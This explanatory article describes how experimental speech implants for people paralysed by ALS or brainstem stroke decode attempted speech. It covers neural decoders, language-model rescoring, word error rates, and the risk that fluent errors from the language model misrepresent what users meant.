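# Speech implants for paralysed people: whether the words are the user's or the language model's

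## What do speech implants record, and who uses them?

A speech implant uses electrodes in or on the brain, together with software, to turn a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text or a synthetic voice. It is a brain–computer interface, a device that lets people control a computer with brain activity instead of muscles. Its users know what they want to say but can no longer say it intelligibly. Most have either amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, or damage from a brainstem stroke. The devices are experimental and available only in clinical trials.

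The software has two main parts, a neural decoder and a language model. The decoder, a trained network, estimates from the recordings which speech sounds the person is trying to make. The language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words, then helps to pick the sentence. Because the language model favours likely sentences, an implant can produce fluent text that its user never tried to say.

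### How people lose speech and keep language

Speaking requires coordinating more than 100 muscles of the larynx, face and breathing system, according to *Management of Dysarthria in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*. The commands for those muscles leave the brain through the motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface that runs from the top of the head down towards each ear. Nerve fibres called the corticobulbar tract carry the commands to clusters of cells in the brainstem that control the tongue, lips, jaw and throat. Finding words and building sentences relies on a wider network of brain areas, so damage to the motor route can leave someone unable to speak while their language remains intact.

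ALS damages the whole length of that route. It kills cells in the motor cortex and the brainstem cells that control the muscles, and degrades the connecting fibres, according to *Dysphagia and Dysarthria in Neurodegenerative Diseases*. Speech becomes slow, slurred and nasal (dysarthria), and patients may eventually lose all articulation (anarthria). In most cases intelligibility falls below 90% within 18 to 24 months of the first symptoms, and natural speech is typically gone by the third year, according to *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*. *To Treat or Not to Treat*, a review of speech treatment, reports dysarthria in up to 93% of patients whose disease begins in the mouth and throat, and estimates that 80% of those whose disease begins elsewhere later develop mouth and throat symptoms.

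In a brainstem stroke, a blocked or bleeding vessel suddenly destroys tissue at the front of the pons, where fibres from the motor cortex pass through the brainstem. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) explains that the cerebrum, which lies above the pons, stays mostly unharmed. The most severe outcome is locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake and aware but cannot speak or move their limbs, and often communicates only by moving their eyes up and down.

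Most of these people, though not all, keep their language abilities. Among the ALS patients studied in *Alzheimer's Disease Co‐Pathology and Cognitive Impairment in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, 41% had no cognitive or behavioural impairment, 15% also had frontotemporal dementia, and a screening test found language deficits in 13.2%. Voity and colleagues note that many patients recover comprehension after a brainstem stroke but still have some trouble with complex sentences and working memory. Trials are therefore selective. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) describes the suitable candidate as someone with a severe and irreversible loss of speech who still understands language, can formulate what to say and gets little benefit from ordinary communication aids.

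Those aids are slow. The best-documented user, Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whom the trial calls T15, typed about six words a minute with a mouse that he steered with his head. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) reports his typing speed and his full marks on a test of mental status. *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, gives his name.

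### Why the motor cortex still carries the commands

Before the trial reported in *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria* (Moses, Metzger and colleagues, 2021), nobody knew whether the brain would still produce usable speech commands after years of silence. The participant was 36 and had lost his speech at 20 to a stroke in the pons, but the researchers could still decode words from his motor cortex. This makes anatomical sense, because the stroke damage lies downstream of the cortex. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman known as Bravo-3, whose stroke was more than 18 years earlier. When she tried to move her lips, tongue or jaw, each attempt still produced its own pattern of brain activity.

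ALS is the harder case because the disease kills cells in the motor cortex, but enough of the system remains for implants to record speech-related activity. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) recorded from T12, a woman with ALS who could make sounds but not intelligible words. Using one second of activity from a premotor area called 6v, a simple classifier could tell apart 33 movements of the face and mouth with 92% accuracy, 50 words with 94% and 39 phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, with 62%. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) found that T15's speech-related activity kept much the same pattern for at least 19 months. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* reports steady decoding over 25 months in another man. All three people with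 ALS could still move their faces or make sounds, so their results don't show what happens to the signal once a person has lost all movement.

### Electrodes inside the cortex and on its surface

Microelectrode arrays, one of the two main kinds of electrode used in speech implants, go into the cortex. Each of T15's four arrays is a square 3.2 mm across, with 64 electrodes that reach 1.5 mm deep and each record the firing of one or a few neurons. Willett and colleagues found that neurons related to the jaw, larynx, lips and tongue are mixed together within the area of a single array, which is why such a small patch is enough.

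Electrocorticography uses sheets of electrodes that lie on the surface of the brain. Each electrode records the summed activity of many neurons beneath it. The sheet that Moses and colleagues used measured 6.7 by 3.5 cm and held 128 flat, disc-shaped electrodes 4 mm apart; Bravo-3's has 253 channels. A sheet can't record single neurons in detail, but it covers a much larger area. Its decoder may also need less retraining. After Metzger and colleagues stopped retraining a classifier that distinguished 26 code words, it still averaged 96.8% accuracy across 19 later sessions. T15's decoder, by contrast, adjusts continuously in the background to follow slow shifts in his signals.

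In all four of these people, a connector through the skin links the electrodes to outside computers. The company Paradromics makes a wireless alternative, which surgeons at the University of Michigan implanted in its first user in June 2026, as Fromson announced for the hospital in *University of Michigan implants first-in-human Paradromics wireless brain-computer interface*.

### Attempted speech and inner speech

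Researchers train these decoders on attempted speech. The user tries to move the lips, tongue and larynx to say the words, aloud or silently, though little or nothing intelligible comes out. Bravo-3 made no sound, but Metzger and colleagues distinguish her attempts from imagined speech because she was working her speech muscles as hard as her paralysis allowed. Many users come to prefer silent attempts. T12 found them less tiring, and T15 switched to them on his own initiative at home, where his rate rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50.

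Inner speech means words said in the head with no attempt to move the muscles of speech. The distinction between inner and attempted speech matters for privacy, because people say many things in their heads that they would never say aloud. Electrodes can pick up both, and Paradromics (2026) reports distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech in its first participant.

### From fifty words to daily use

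In 2021, Moses and colleagues decoded sentences built from a vocabulary of 50 words. In 2023, Willett and colleagues raised the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and Metzger and colleagues added a synthetic voice and an animated face. In 2024, Card and colleagues reduced errors enough for ordinary conversation, and in 2026 the same group reported more than 3,800 hours of use in T15's home with no researcher present.

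| Participant | Cause of speech loss | Electrodes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial participant | Stroke in the pons | Surface sheet, 128 electrodes | Moses and colleagues |
| T12 | ALS | Four arrays inside the cortex, two of them in area 6v | Willett and colleagues |
| Bravo-3 | Brainstem stroke | Surface sheet, 253 channels | Metzger and colleagues |
| T15 | ALS | Four arrays inside the cortex, 256 electrodes | Card and colleagues, 2024; Card and colleagues, 2026 |

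In November 2026, T15's research group described a newer participant, T21, a trained singer with ALS who used her implant to sing a musical scale, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). The detailed evidence still comes from a handful of people, and much of it from T15 alone.

### Three meanings of "intended speech"

Researchers often say that an implant decodes the user's "intended speech", which can mean the message, the words or the articulation. If a patient wants the nurse to leave a feeding tube in place, that wish is the message. The words are the ones the patient chooses to express it, such as "I do not want the tube removed" or "please leave the tube in". The articulation is the sequence of movements that would say those words aloud. The three usually agree, but a person can choose words that fail to convey the message,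 or choose the right words and mispronounce them.

A speech implant measures only articulation. Willett and colleagues also placed two arrays in area 44, part of Broca's area, which textbooks link to the higher-level planning of speech. Those arrays recorded little or no information about movements, phonemes or words, and decoding accuracy stayed below 12%. The decoders' mistakes also suggest that implants measure articulation, because in both T12 and T15 the decoder tended to confuse phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways. A device that picked up meanings should sometimes put "nurse" for "doctor", but Bravo-3's implant turned "How is your cold" into "Your old", which is similar in sound rather than meaning.

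Words and articulation are less separate in the brain than in theory. One of T12's arrays carried information about the coming speech while she was still waiting for the signal to begin. The title *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, from a paper that draws on T12 and T15, describes this region as planning words. The anatomy is also under revision, as Isaacs-Thomas (2026) reported from a neuroscience conference in *Our Map of Speech Production in the Brain May Need a Revamp*. But a plan for saying a word is different from the reason for saying it, and these teams' large-vocabulary decoders output probabilities of speech sounds. The software has to work out the words from those sounds, and the listener still has to work out what the user means. Some researchers use a separate term, "language BCI", for research into how the brain represents intended meaning.

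### Word error rate

The standard score for a speech implant is the word error rate, which comes from automatic speech recognition. Researchers usually measure it in a copy task, where the user attempts a sentence shown on a screen and everyone therefore knows the right answer. They count the words that the system substituted (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I), and divide by the number of words the user attempted (N):

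word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The patient with the feeding tube might attempt to say "I do not want the tube removed" and have the system output "I do want the tube removed". The system has dropped one word of seven, so the word error rate is 14.3%, but the patient appears to have asked for the opposite of what he or she wants. If the system had instead written "this tube" for "the tube", the error rate would have been the same, with no harm done. If it had written "please leave the tube in", it would have conveyed the right message with an error rate of 71.4%, because only "the" and "tube" match.

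The formula gives every word the same weight, regardless of its role in the sentence, and compares the output with the words the user attempted, not with the intended message. In examples from Metzger and colleagues, "You got your wish" became "You get your wish", and "No tell me why" became "So tell me why". Each has one wrong word in four, an error rate of 25%, but the second has lost a "no".

Even a low average error rate can leave mistakes in many sentences. Card and colleagues reported a word error rate of 2.5% for T15 in 2024. If errors fell on words independently, about 16% of seven-word sentences would contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that share. The average also doesn't show whether the wrong words were minor ones like "the" or ones that can reverse the meaning, like "not". T15's own ratings at home have a similar limit, because he calls a sentence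 "mostly correct" if at least two thirds of it is right, as he told the researchers in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026).

One sentence that T15 put in that class reads "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". He knew that something in it was wrong, but a listener could only have wondered, and would have had no reason to doubt a more ordinary sentence. "Your old" sounds wrong, so a listener can ask again, but "I do want the tube removed" sounds like a decision. It is hard to know whether a fluent sentence is the user's, because outside the copy task there is no sentence on a screen to check it against, and the user needs the implant to say whether it is right.

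## How do neural signals become sentences?

The most fully documented speech implant is the one T15 uses at home, which Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis described in 2026. Its neural decoder takes only the brain recordings as input. Every later stage, including the one that puts the first words on the screen, combines the decoder's output with a language model.

| Stage | Input | Output |
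|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | Voltages from 256 electrodes | 512 numbers every 20 ms |
| Neural decoder | Those numbers | 41 probabilities every 80 ms |
| Beam search with an n-gram model | The phoneme probabilities | Words on the screen as the user speaks, then 100 candidate sentences |
| Rescoring with a large language model | The 100 candidates | One sentence |

### From voltages to phoneme probabilities

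The equipment samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, so the software keeps only the frequencies in which spikes show up, from 250 to 5,000 Hz, and subtracts noise shared by the 64 electrodes of an array. It then counts the spikes at each electrode, meaning the times the voltage drops past a threshold of 4.5 times its usual size. It also averages the squared signal to get a measure called spike-band power, which also reflects spikes too faint to reach the threshold.

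For every 20 ms bin, the software computes two measurements from each of 256 electrodes, giving 512 numbers. It rescales them against the previous 5 to 20 sentences to avoid decoding slow changes in the recordings as speech. At T15's silent speaking rate of about 50 words a minute, a three-word sentence lasts 3.6 seconds and yields about 92,000 numbers.

The neural decoder is a transformer, the type of network that large language models also use. Every 80 ms it converts the neural signals into a probability for each of 41 classes: the 39 phonemes (speech sounds), silence, and "blank", which stands for no new sound. Card and colleagues switched to the transformer about 600 days after T15's surgery. Before that they used a recurrent network, an older design, with the same 41 classes.

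For one 80 ms step, the decoder might give a probability of 50% to the vowel in "may" and 30% to the vowel in "me", and divide the rest among the other classes (the percentages are invented). It passes on all 41 probabilities, so the second most likely sound can still end up in the sentence.

### Training without timings

Researchers train the decoder on recordings paired with the correct sentences, which come from the copy task and from T15's own conversations when he has confirmed the wording. They use a pronouncing dictionary to convert each sentence into phonemes. "Call Maeve tonight" becomes eleven phonemes, with three for "call", three for "Maeve" and five for "tonight". But nobody can mark where in the recording each phoneme begins, because T15 either vocalises unintelligibly or makes no sound.

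A method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) makes those timings unnecessary. It treats the decoder's output as a string of labels, one for each 80 ms step. To shorten the string into phonemes, it merges identical neighbouring labels, then deletes the blanks. For example, the word "call" has three sounds, written K, AO and L. Over four steps, with a dash for a blank, "K K AO L" and "K – AO L" both shorten to "K AO L", as do five other strings. A blank between two identical labels also stops them from being merged, which preserves real repeats, as when someone pronounces both n sounds in the middle of "unknown".

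Training adds up the probabilities of all the strings that shorten to the right answer:

P(phonemes | recording) = Σ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

The sum runs over those strings, T is the number of steps, and each p is the probability that the decoder gives to the string's label at that step. Training adjusts the network to raise the sum. A three-word sentence spans about 45 steps, and more than a thousand trillion strings can shorten to its phonemes, but a standard algorithm computes the sum without listing them. Any string with the right sounds in the right order counts towards the sum, so the researchers don't have to supply the timing of each sound.

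The software uses the same calculation to measure the neural evidence for a candidate sentence. It looks up the sentence's phonemes and works out how much probability the decoder's outputs give them.

To keep the decoder up to date while T15 uses it, the software randomly assigns each new sentence to either the training data (67% chance) or the test data (33% chance). An updated decoder replaces the current one only if it does better on the test sentences.

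### Why the decoder needs a language model

"There" and "they're" have identical phonemes, so the neural evidence for them is identical too, and only a language model can tell them apart. Feghhi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LightBeam*, point out that software that always chose the likelier word immediately could never produce "They're happy". The software has to keep both options until the next word arrives.

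Noise is a bigger problem. Nicholas Card, the lead author of the T15 papers, wrote in Discover Magazine that the 2024 system deciphered phoneme sequences with over 90% accuracy. Even at that level, errors add up over a sentence. If each phoneme independently had a 90% chance of being right, all eleven in "call Maeve tonight" would be right only 31% of the time.

More brain recordings would help, but they are scarce. The public dataset from T15 has 10,948 sentences, collected over 20 months. Feghhi and colleagues attribute the heavy reliance on language models to datasets this small. Text is plentiful by comparison, and the n-gram model in T15's system was trained on millions of sentences.

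A decoder could also map brain activity straight to whole words, as Moses and colleagues did with a vocabulary of 50. Card notes that for a large vocabulary, the user would have to attempt every word in the dictionary several times, which could take months. If the decoder identifies phonemes instead, a word only has to be listed in the system's vocabulary, and T15's lists more than 125,000. The system can't output an unlisted name as a word, however clearly he attempts it, but he can spell it by attempting each letter in a spelling mode or by using an on-screen keyboard that he controls with his eyes.

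### Building sentences with beam search

An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the few words before it, using counts from a large body of text. T15's 2024 system had a 5-gram model, which uses the previous four words. In Card's example, the model gives "today" a higher probability than "potato" after "I am very good". Multiplying the probabilities of the words gives the probability of the sentence.

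A vocabulary of 125,000 words allows nearly 2,000 trillion three-word sequences, too many to score one by one. Beam search instead builds sentences step by step. After each output from the neural decoder, it extends its partial sentences, updates their scores and discards the weakest. The scores already include the n-gram model's probabilities, so a partial sentence can score poorly because its sounds don't match the decoder's output well or because its wording is unusual.

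The search can't recover a candidate sentence once it has discarded it. If the right sentence begins with an unlikely word, it can be dropped before the sounds that would have supported it arrive. To limit this, the search keeps many candidates. T15's research group released a benchmark version of his system, with recordings, for other teams to improve on. According to Feghhi and colleagues, its search follows up to 7,000 candidates at once and drops one only when its score falls more than 17 points behind the leader's on a logarithmic scale.

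While T15 is speaking, the leading words appear on his screen about 160 to 240 ms behind his attempt. They are provisional.

### Rescoring when the user stops

The *Peer Review File* (2026), published with the group's paper, describes five steps the software takes to reprocess the whole sentence once T15 stops speaking. The software rescales and smooths the recordings again, runs them through the neural decoder a second time, and sends the new phoneme probabilities to the language model. A larger n-gram model then picks the 100 most likely sentences, and a large language model reranks them. Words on the screen can therefore change after he has finished speaking.

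The median wait is 1.8 seconds, nearly all of it in the language-model steps, and it rises to 5.2 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. With the older recurrent network, the median was 2.7 seconds. Switching to a transformer made the language-model steps faster, although the group had not changed them. According to the group, the beam search has fewer alternatives to explore because the phoneme probabilities are more accurate.

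A large language model can take the whole sentence into account, not just the last four words. The benchmark version uses OPT-6.7B, an openly available model from 2022 with 6.7 billion parameters. Since the 361st day after surgery, T15's home system has also given its language model his recent sentences, so the same attempt can produce different words in different conversations. Longer context takes more computing time. In a Stanford student project on a similar system, Ellie Tanimura cut time and memory use by more than 40% by summarising the context, with only a minor loss of accuracy. In the supplement to the 2026 paper, T15 told Card and colleagues that the decoder does much better with more context and is weak on sentences of about three words or fewer.

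Rescoring can only reorder the candidate list. Cinà (2026), in *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring*, used the older recurrent network and a smaller, 3-gram model to build lists of 100 candidates for 1,397 of T15's copy-task sentences. The right sentence was at the top of the list for 68% of them and somewhere on it for 89%. For the other 11%, no rescoring model could have selected the right sentence.

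Cinà also compared several rescoring models, some of which received the whole list with a written instruction to choose the "most fluent, natural English sentence". The most fluent sentence may not be the one the user meant, and Cinà acknowledges that the instruction could favour fluency over correctness. But when the correct sentence and the most fluent one differed, one of the models, a commercial system called Jev that was trained to choose among fixed options, picked the correct one more often.

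### The scoring rule

To rank the candidates, the software needs a single number that combines the neural evidence with the language model. Bayes' rule shows how to get one. Let x be the brain recording and h a candidate sentence. The probability that the user attempted h, given the recording, is

P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / P(x)

P(x | h) is how probable this recording would be if the user had attempted h. P(h) is how probable the sentence was before anyone looked at the recording, and the language model supplies it. P(x) is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

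log P(h | x) = log P(x | h) + log P(h) + constant

Call the first term a(h), the log neural evidence, and the second g(h), the log language-model probability. The best bet is the sentence with the highest a(h) + g(h). Working systems add a weight, λ, on the brain:

score(h) = λ·a(h) + g(h)

Cinà gives λ as 0.3 in T15's published system. There is a case for using a value below 1, which gives the brain recording less weight than Bayes' rule would. Neighbouring outputs of the decoder draw on much of the same brain activity, but the calculation multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent, so a(h) overstates the evidence from the recording. The decoder also outputs the probability of phonemes given the recording, whereas the rule requires P(x | h). Because the decoder was trained on English sentences, its outputs may already favour common sequences of sounds, which the language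 model then favours again. Shrinking a(h) is a rough correction for both problems.

After rescoring, the rule has to include two language models. Feghhi and colleagues report the weights that the benchmark version uses on T15's data:

score(h) = 0.325·a(h) + 0.45·g₁(h) + 0.55·g₂(h)

Here g₁ comes from the 5-gram model and g₂ from OPT-6.7B. Their weights add up to 1, so this is the same rule as before, with g(h) as a weighted average of g₁ and g₂. T15's home system may use other settings.

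Card describes the outcome of this balancing as "a highly educated guess" about what the user is trying to say.

### "Call Maeve tonight"

The guess could go wrong if, for example, a user tried to say "call Maeve tonight" and the strongest alternative on the candidate list was "call me tonight". The mouth forms the vowels of "Maeve" and "me" similarly, and the only other difference is the v.

| Candidate | a(h) | g(h) | Score at λ = 0.325 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 6 |
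|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| call Maeve tonight | −3.0 | −13.0 | −14.0 | −16.0 | −31.0 |
| call me tonight | −4.2 | −7.0 | −8.4 | −11.2 | −32.2 |

The scores are natural logarithms, so the one closer to zero wins. The neural evidence favours the right sentence by 1.2 points, which means that the recording fits it about 3.3 times as well. But the language model favours the rival by 6 points, making it about 400 times as probable. At λ = 1 the rival wins, −11.2 to −16.0. For the attempted sentence to win,

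−3.0λ − 13.0 > −4.2λ − 7.0

which simplifies to 1.2λ > 6, or λ > 5.

The correct sentence fitted the recorded brain signal better, but the system still printed the other one. It shows only the sentence it chose, with no indication that this sentence was the poorer fit.

The rule has worked correctly here. If the language model's probabilities matched how often this user says each sentence, choosing "call me tonight" on this evidence would be right about 99 times in 100. The weakness is that g(h) comes from other people's text, and someone whose daughter is called Maeve may say her name every day. A language model trained on that person's own messages might give the sentence with her name a higher g(h), and any value above −8.2 would have been enough for the rule to choose it at λ = 1.

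### How researchers choose the weight on the brain

Setting λ above 5 would get "Maeve" right but cause errors in many other sentences. With so much weight on the brain signal, mistakes in the phoneme probabilities would carry through to the words, and noise in one vowel might turn an attempted "call me" into "call Maeve". Researchers therefore try a range of weights and keep the one that gives the lowest word error rate on a set of known sentences. Cinà tried values from 0 to 5 on 419 of T15's sentences, and 0.3 did best without rescoring.

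The best value of λ also depends on the language models. It rose to 0.40 when Cinà rescored with OPT-6.7B, and to 2.0 with Jev. In that set-up, λ weighs the brain signals only against the n-gram model, and the rescoring model's score enters separately. Cinà tentatively suggests that Jev took over scoring how well candidates read as English, so the n-gram model's score mattered less.

On the benchmark data, two decoders with different designs weight the brain and the large language model in much the same ratio. LightBeam, the decoder that Feghhi and colleagues built, applies a large language model about once a second during the beam search, not only at the end. It can therefore use a smaller n-gram model, which reduces the memory it needs from about 320 GB to about 10 GB. On T15's data it gives the brain a weight of 0.4 and the large language model 1.2, a ratio of one to three, and the original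 benchmark decoder has almost the same ratio. On T12's data the ratio is one to two in both. The brain's influence also depends on how far apart the candidates are in a(h) and in g(h), so these ratios don't mean that it makes a third or a half of the decision. Measuring its influence takes experiments that remove the language model.

A weight that minimises average error suits typical sentences, and the sentences in these datasets were not the users' own. Most of T15's came from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, with smaller numbers from web text and word lists. A person's family names and favourite phrases are rare or missing in such material, so a weight that works well on these datasets may work less well on those names and phrases.

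A better neural decoder doesn't always produce better sentences. In *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24*, Willett, Li and colleagues (2024) report that they have routinely seen lower phoneme error rates fail to lower the word error rate. One team in their competition cut its decoder's phoneme error rate to about 15%, but that decoder made more word errors than the standard one when combined with the same language models. A likely reason is that the search for a sentence uses the probabilities of all the phonemes at each step, not just the top one. The language model can still recover the right phoneme if it comes a close second, but is much less likely to if the decoder gives it almost no probability.

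### Systems in which the language model writes the sentence

T15's system uses its large language model to choose a sentence from a list, but in some other designs a language model writes the sentence. In the winning entry to the 2024 competition, GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, merged ten sentences into one, each derived from the output of a separately trained neural decoder. The team in third place used a similar method and noted that its language model could produce sentences that were not among the candidates. Before the team trained the model further on this task, unwanted introductions and invented text were the largest source of word errors.

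Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, eliminated the candidate list. They first trained a network on 367 hours of recordings from people and monkeys, then trained it to convert brain activity into the numerical form in which a language model represents text or sound. The language model receives the result with an instruction to decode it into an English sentence, which it generates piece by piece. Each choice is partly random, so the same recording could produce different sentences on two runs. These systems still make more errors than the kind T15 uses.

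A single network that goes from brain activity to finished sentence would also be harder to check, because it gives no separate values of a(h) and g(h) to compare. With the scoring rule, a researcher can leave out g(h) and see which candidate the neural evidence best supports, which in the invented example was "call Maeve tonight".

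## When does the language model add words the user did not attempt?

In the invented example of "call Maeve tonight", the language model's bias toward common wording outweighed the sounds the user had attempted. Real cases are harder to find because, in ordinary conversation, only the user knows what the sentence should have been. The best public examples are in a 2026 paper by Card and colleagues, which prints twelve sentences from T15's daily use with his ratings. He marked nine of them as wrong to some degree.

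### Mistakes that read like normal sentences

Six of the nine appear below, some of them shortened.

| On the screen | T15's rating | What a listener might notice |
|---|---|---|
| "thank you and i will have this later" | One word wrong | Nothing |
| "the computer is taking that attention and turning it into words" | One word wrong | "Attention" is a slightly odd choice |
| "i am simply assessing my other needs" | Mostly correct | Stiff wording |
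| "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" | Mostly correct | A strange project, in good English |
| "very decision because you will see so many jokes" | Mostly correct | The opening makes no sense |
| "access to the premium waters for the anna doll" | Incorrect | Very little of it makes sense |

The first sentence is a fluent error, a wrong output that reads as a normal sentence. T15 might have tried to say "read" or "send" where the screen showed "have", or the mistake might be in another word. The paper doesn't print the sentences he attempted, so readers can't tell which words he tried to say.

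Listeners usually catch a transcription mistake because the words don't make sense together. But the language model has already given low scores to candidates that don't read like English, so the mistakes that reach the screen are disproportionately ones that a listener would accept. Some nonsense still gets through, such as "very decision", and anyone who hears it can ask T15 what he meant. Nobody has a reason to ask about "i will have this later", because it makes sense as a sentence.

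A listener who knows the facts can still notice when a fluent sentence is wrong. T15's friends, for example, presumably know whether anyone is making a game for killer whales. A nurse who has just met a patient knows much less about them, and would probably believe any ordinary sentence about pain, food or medication.

Card and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples don't show how common fluent errors are. They also don't prove that the language model caused any particular mistake, because the neural decoder may have misread a sound and scored the wrong sentence higher too. To find out, researchers would have to compare the neural and language-model scores of the candidate sentences. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, calls for studies of whether language models amplify or conceal errors, and for separate counts of harmless and serious ones.

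### Rare words

Names and technical terms are at particular risk because they are rare in training text. Some of the best data on this come from *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). Its system drafts each sentence twice from the same recording, once using phoneme probabilities and once using a less processed form of the brain activity. Across 2,306 copy-task sentences from T12 and T15, only one of the two drafts was right for 951 words.

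In 936 of those cases, the faulty draft contained a different word rather than a gap. About 80% of the 951 were content words, such as nouns and verbs, which carry most of a sentence's meaning. Words absent from the system's training sentences made up 11% of the 951, compared with 3% of all the words in the test. The language model may not have caused all of that difference, because the network that reads the brain activity hadn't been trained on those words either.

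A language model works better when it has been trained on sentences like those the user is attempting. Feghhi and colleagues further trained theirs on sentences from the two participants' copy tasks. Without that step, the word error rate rose from 14.2% to 15.9% for T12 and from 6.4% to 7.3% for T15. This was a favourable case because the training and test sentences came from the same sources. Feghhi and colleagues expect that a new user might need a calibration period for the system to adapt to the user's own phrasing.

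T15 told Card and colleagues that he thought most of his completely incorrect sentences came from "trying to get the exact right word", according to the supplement to the 2026 paper.

### Very short sentences

Very short sentences give the language model little context, and T15 finds that the decoder handles them badly. In a long sentence, each word limits what the others could plausibly be. If a user attempts "the doctor said no, so we went home", the surrounding words help to identify the "no". When "no" is the whole utterance, the model can only favour common openings, and "so", "now" and "oh" are all common. The neural evidence is also limited, because the word has just two phonemes.

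Part of this weakness may come from T15's two-thirds threshold for rating a sentence "mostly correct". With two wrong words, a twelve-word sentence is still 83% correct, but a three-word sentence is only 33% correct, and he would rate it "incorrect". Even so, the weakness matters in practice because people often answer important questions in one or two words, which give a listener little or no context for spotting a mistake.

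### Dialects, other languages and unlisted words

If a bilingual user switches to Tagalog for a sentence, a system with a fixed English vocabulary can only output similar-sounding English words. The result may be obvious nonsense, but it may also be a fluent English sentence unrelated to what the user tried to say. The "anna doll" in T15's sentence could be the system's substitute for a name or product missing from its vocabulary, though only he could confirm that.

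Dialect can affect both pronunciation and wording. The software looks up how each word sounds in a dictionary of American English, but many people pronounce words differently. This seems to matter little for the two participants with public data. When Feghhi and colleagues allowed several pronunciations for each word, the error rate hardly changed for T12 and stayed the same for T15. These results are weak evidence of how the software would perform for someone with a strong Glaswegian accent, for example.

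Ordinary speech recognition has been much less accurate for some dialects than for others. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five commercial systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to the part of the software that recognises sounds.

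An implant may avoid some of that problem because its decoder learns from the user's own attempts to speak. If the user always pronounces a word the same way, the decoder can learn to match that pattern to the dictionary's phonemes. But the language model learned from other people's text and may "correct" a dialect's grammar. In African American English, for example, "she been married" can mean that she has been married for a long time. A user who attempts that sentence might get "she's been married", which is standard English but doesn't convey that it has been a long time.

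### Earlier sentences

T15's home system gives its language model recent sentences, which often help the system choose the right candidate. If a user has just mentioned Maeve, "call Maeve tonight" becomes more probable, and the scoring rule may now choose it.

The same mechanism could also spread a mistake. If the screen wrongly shows "killer whales" and the user doesn't correct it, those words stay in the context and make later candidates about whales or the sea more probable. If the user abruptly changes the subject, the system could still favour words related to the old one. These are predictions based on how the software works, not documented cases.

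The supplement describes the context as recently decoded sentences, which would leave out what the other person has just asked. The screen also shows this context to help conversation partners follow the topic, so they have some chance of noticing an earlier mistake.

Corrections can also introduce the software's wording. Since day 462, T15 has been able to replace a wrong word by choosing from a list the software suggests to suit the context. A tired user might accept a word that is only close to the one they meant.

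### Filters

On day 484 the group added a filter for bad language, which deliberately changes the output. T15 can switch it on or off.

How such a filter affects meaning depends on what it does with a swear word. Asterisks show the listener that something is missing, but deleting the word leaves a milder sentence with no sign of the change. Removing every candidate sentence that contains a swear word would be riskier, because the system would print the next candidate, which might mean something else entirely. T15 controls the switch, so he knows when the filter is on, but a listener may not.

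### Choosing a sentence or rewriting it

All these problems can occur in a system like T15's, which chooses from a list of candidates. When a large language model rewrites the candidates instead, it can also add words that appear in none of them.

This approach spread through the Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24, a public competition to decode T12's recordings. Entrants had to decode 1,200 sentences whose correct wording the organisers kept private. The organisers' system, which chooses from a list, had a word error rate of 9.7%. Willett and colleagues report that the top three teams each added another language model.

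The team in second place trained two decoders and had Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, choose between one sentence from each. Llama 2 could choose the wrong sentence, but it couldn't add words of its own. The decoders had error rates of 8.89% and 9.16% on their own, and using Llama 2 to choose lowered the rate to 8.26%.

The third-placed team, which reached 8.9%, gave a language model ten candidate transcripts. *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models* (2024) describes the model's task as generating the "most sensible sentence", which isn't necessarily the one the user attempted. To reduce invented text, the team told the model to choose the most accurate transcript. This helped, but the model could still write a sentence that wasn't on the list, so an instruction is a weaker safeguard than a system that can only select from the candidates.

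The winners used GPT-3.5 to merge ten sentences into one. They also gave it the decoders' phonemes, so it could undo mistakes that earlier language models had introduced. One decoder without merging had an error rate of about 8.1%. Merging lowered the rate to 7.3% when GPT-3.5 learned the task only from examples in its prompt, and to 5.8% after the team trained it on the task.

Later teams have gone further, using T12's recordings and a 2025 version of the benchmark that uses T15's recordings. The 2025 figures below are for the public part of the test.

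| System | Last step | T12's sentences | T15's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' systems | Chooses from a list | 9.76% | 6.67% |
| Second place, 2024 | Chooses between two sentences | 8.26% | – |
| First place, 2024 | Rewrites ten sentences | 5.77% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Chooses from a list | 6.35% | 4.06% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Rewrites several sentences | 5.10% | 1.76% |
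| Feghhi and colleagues, 2026 | Rewrites ten sentences | 5.01% | 2.08% |
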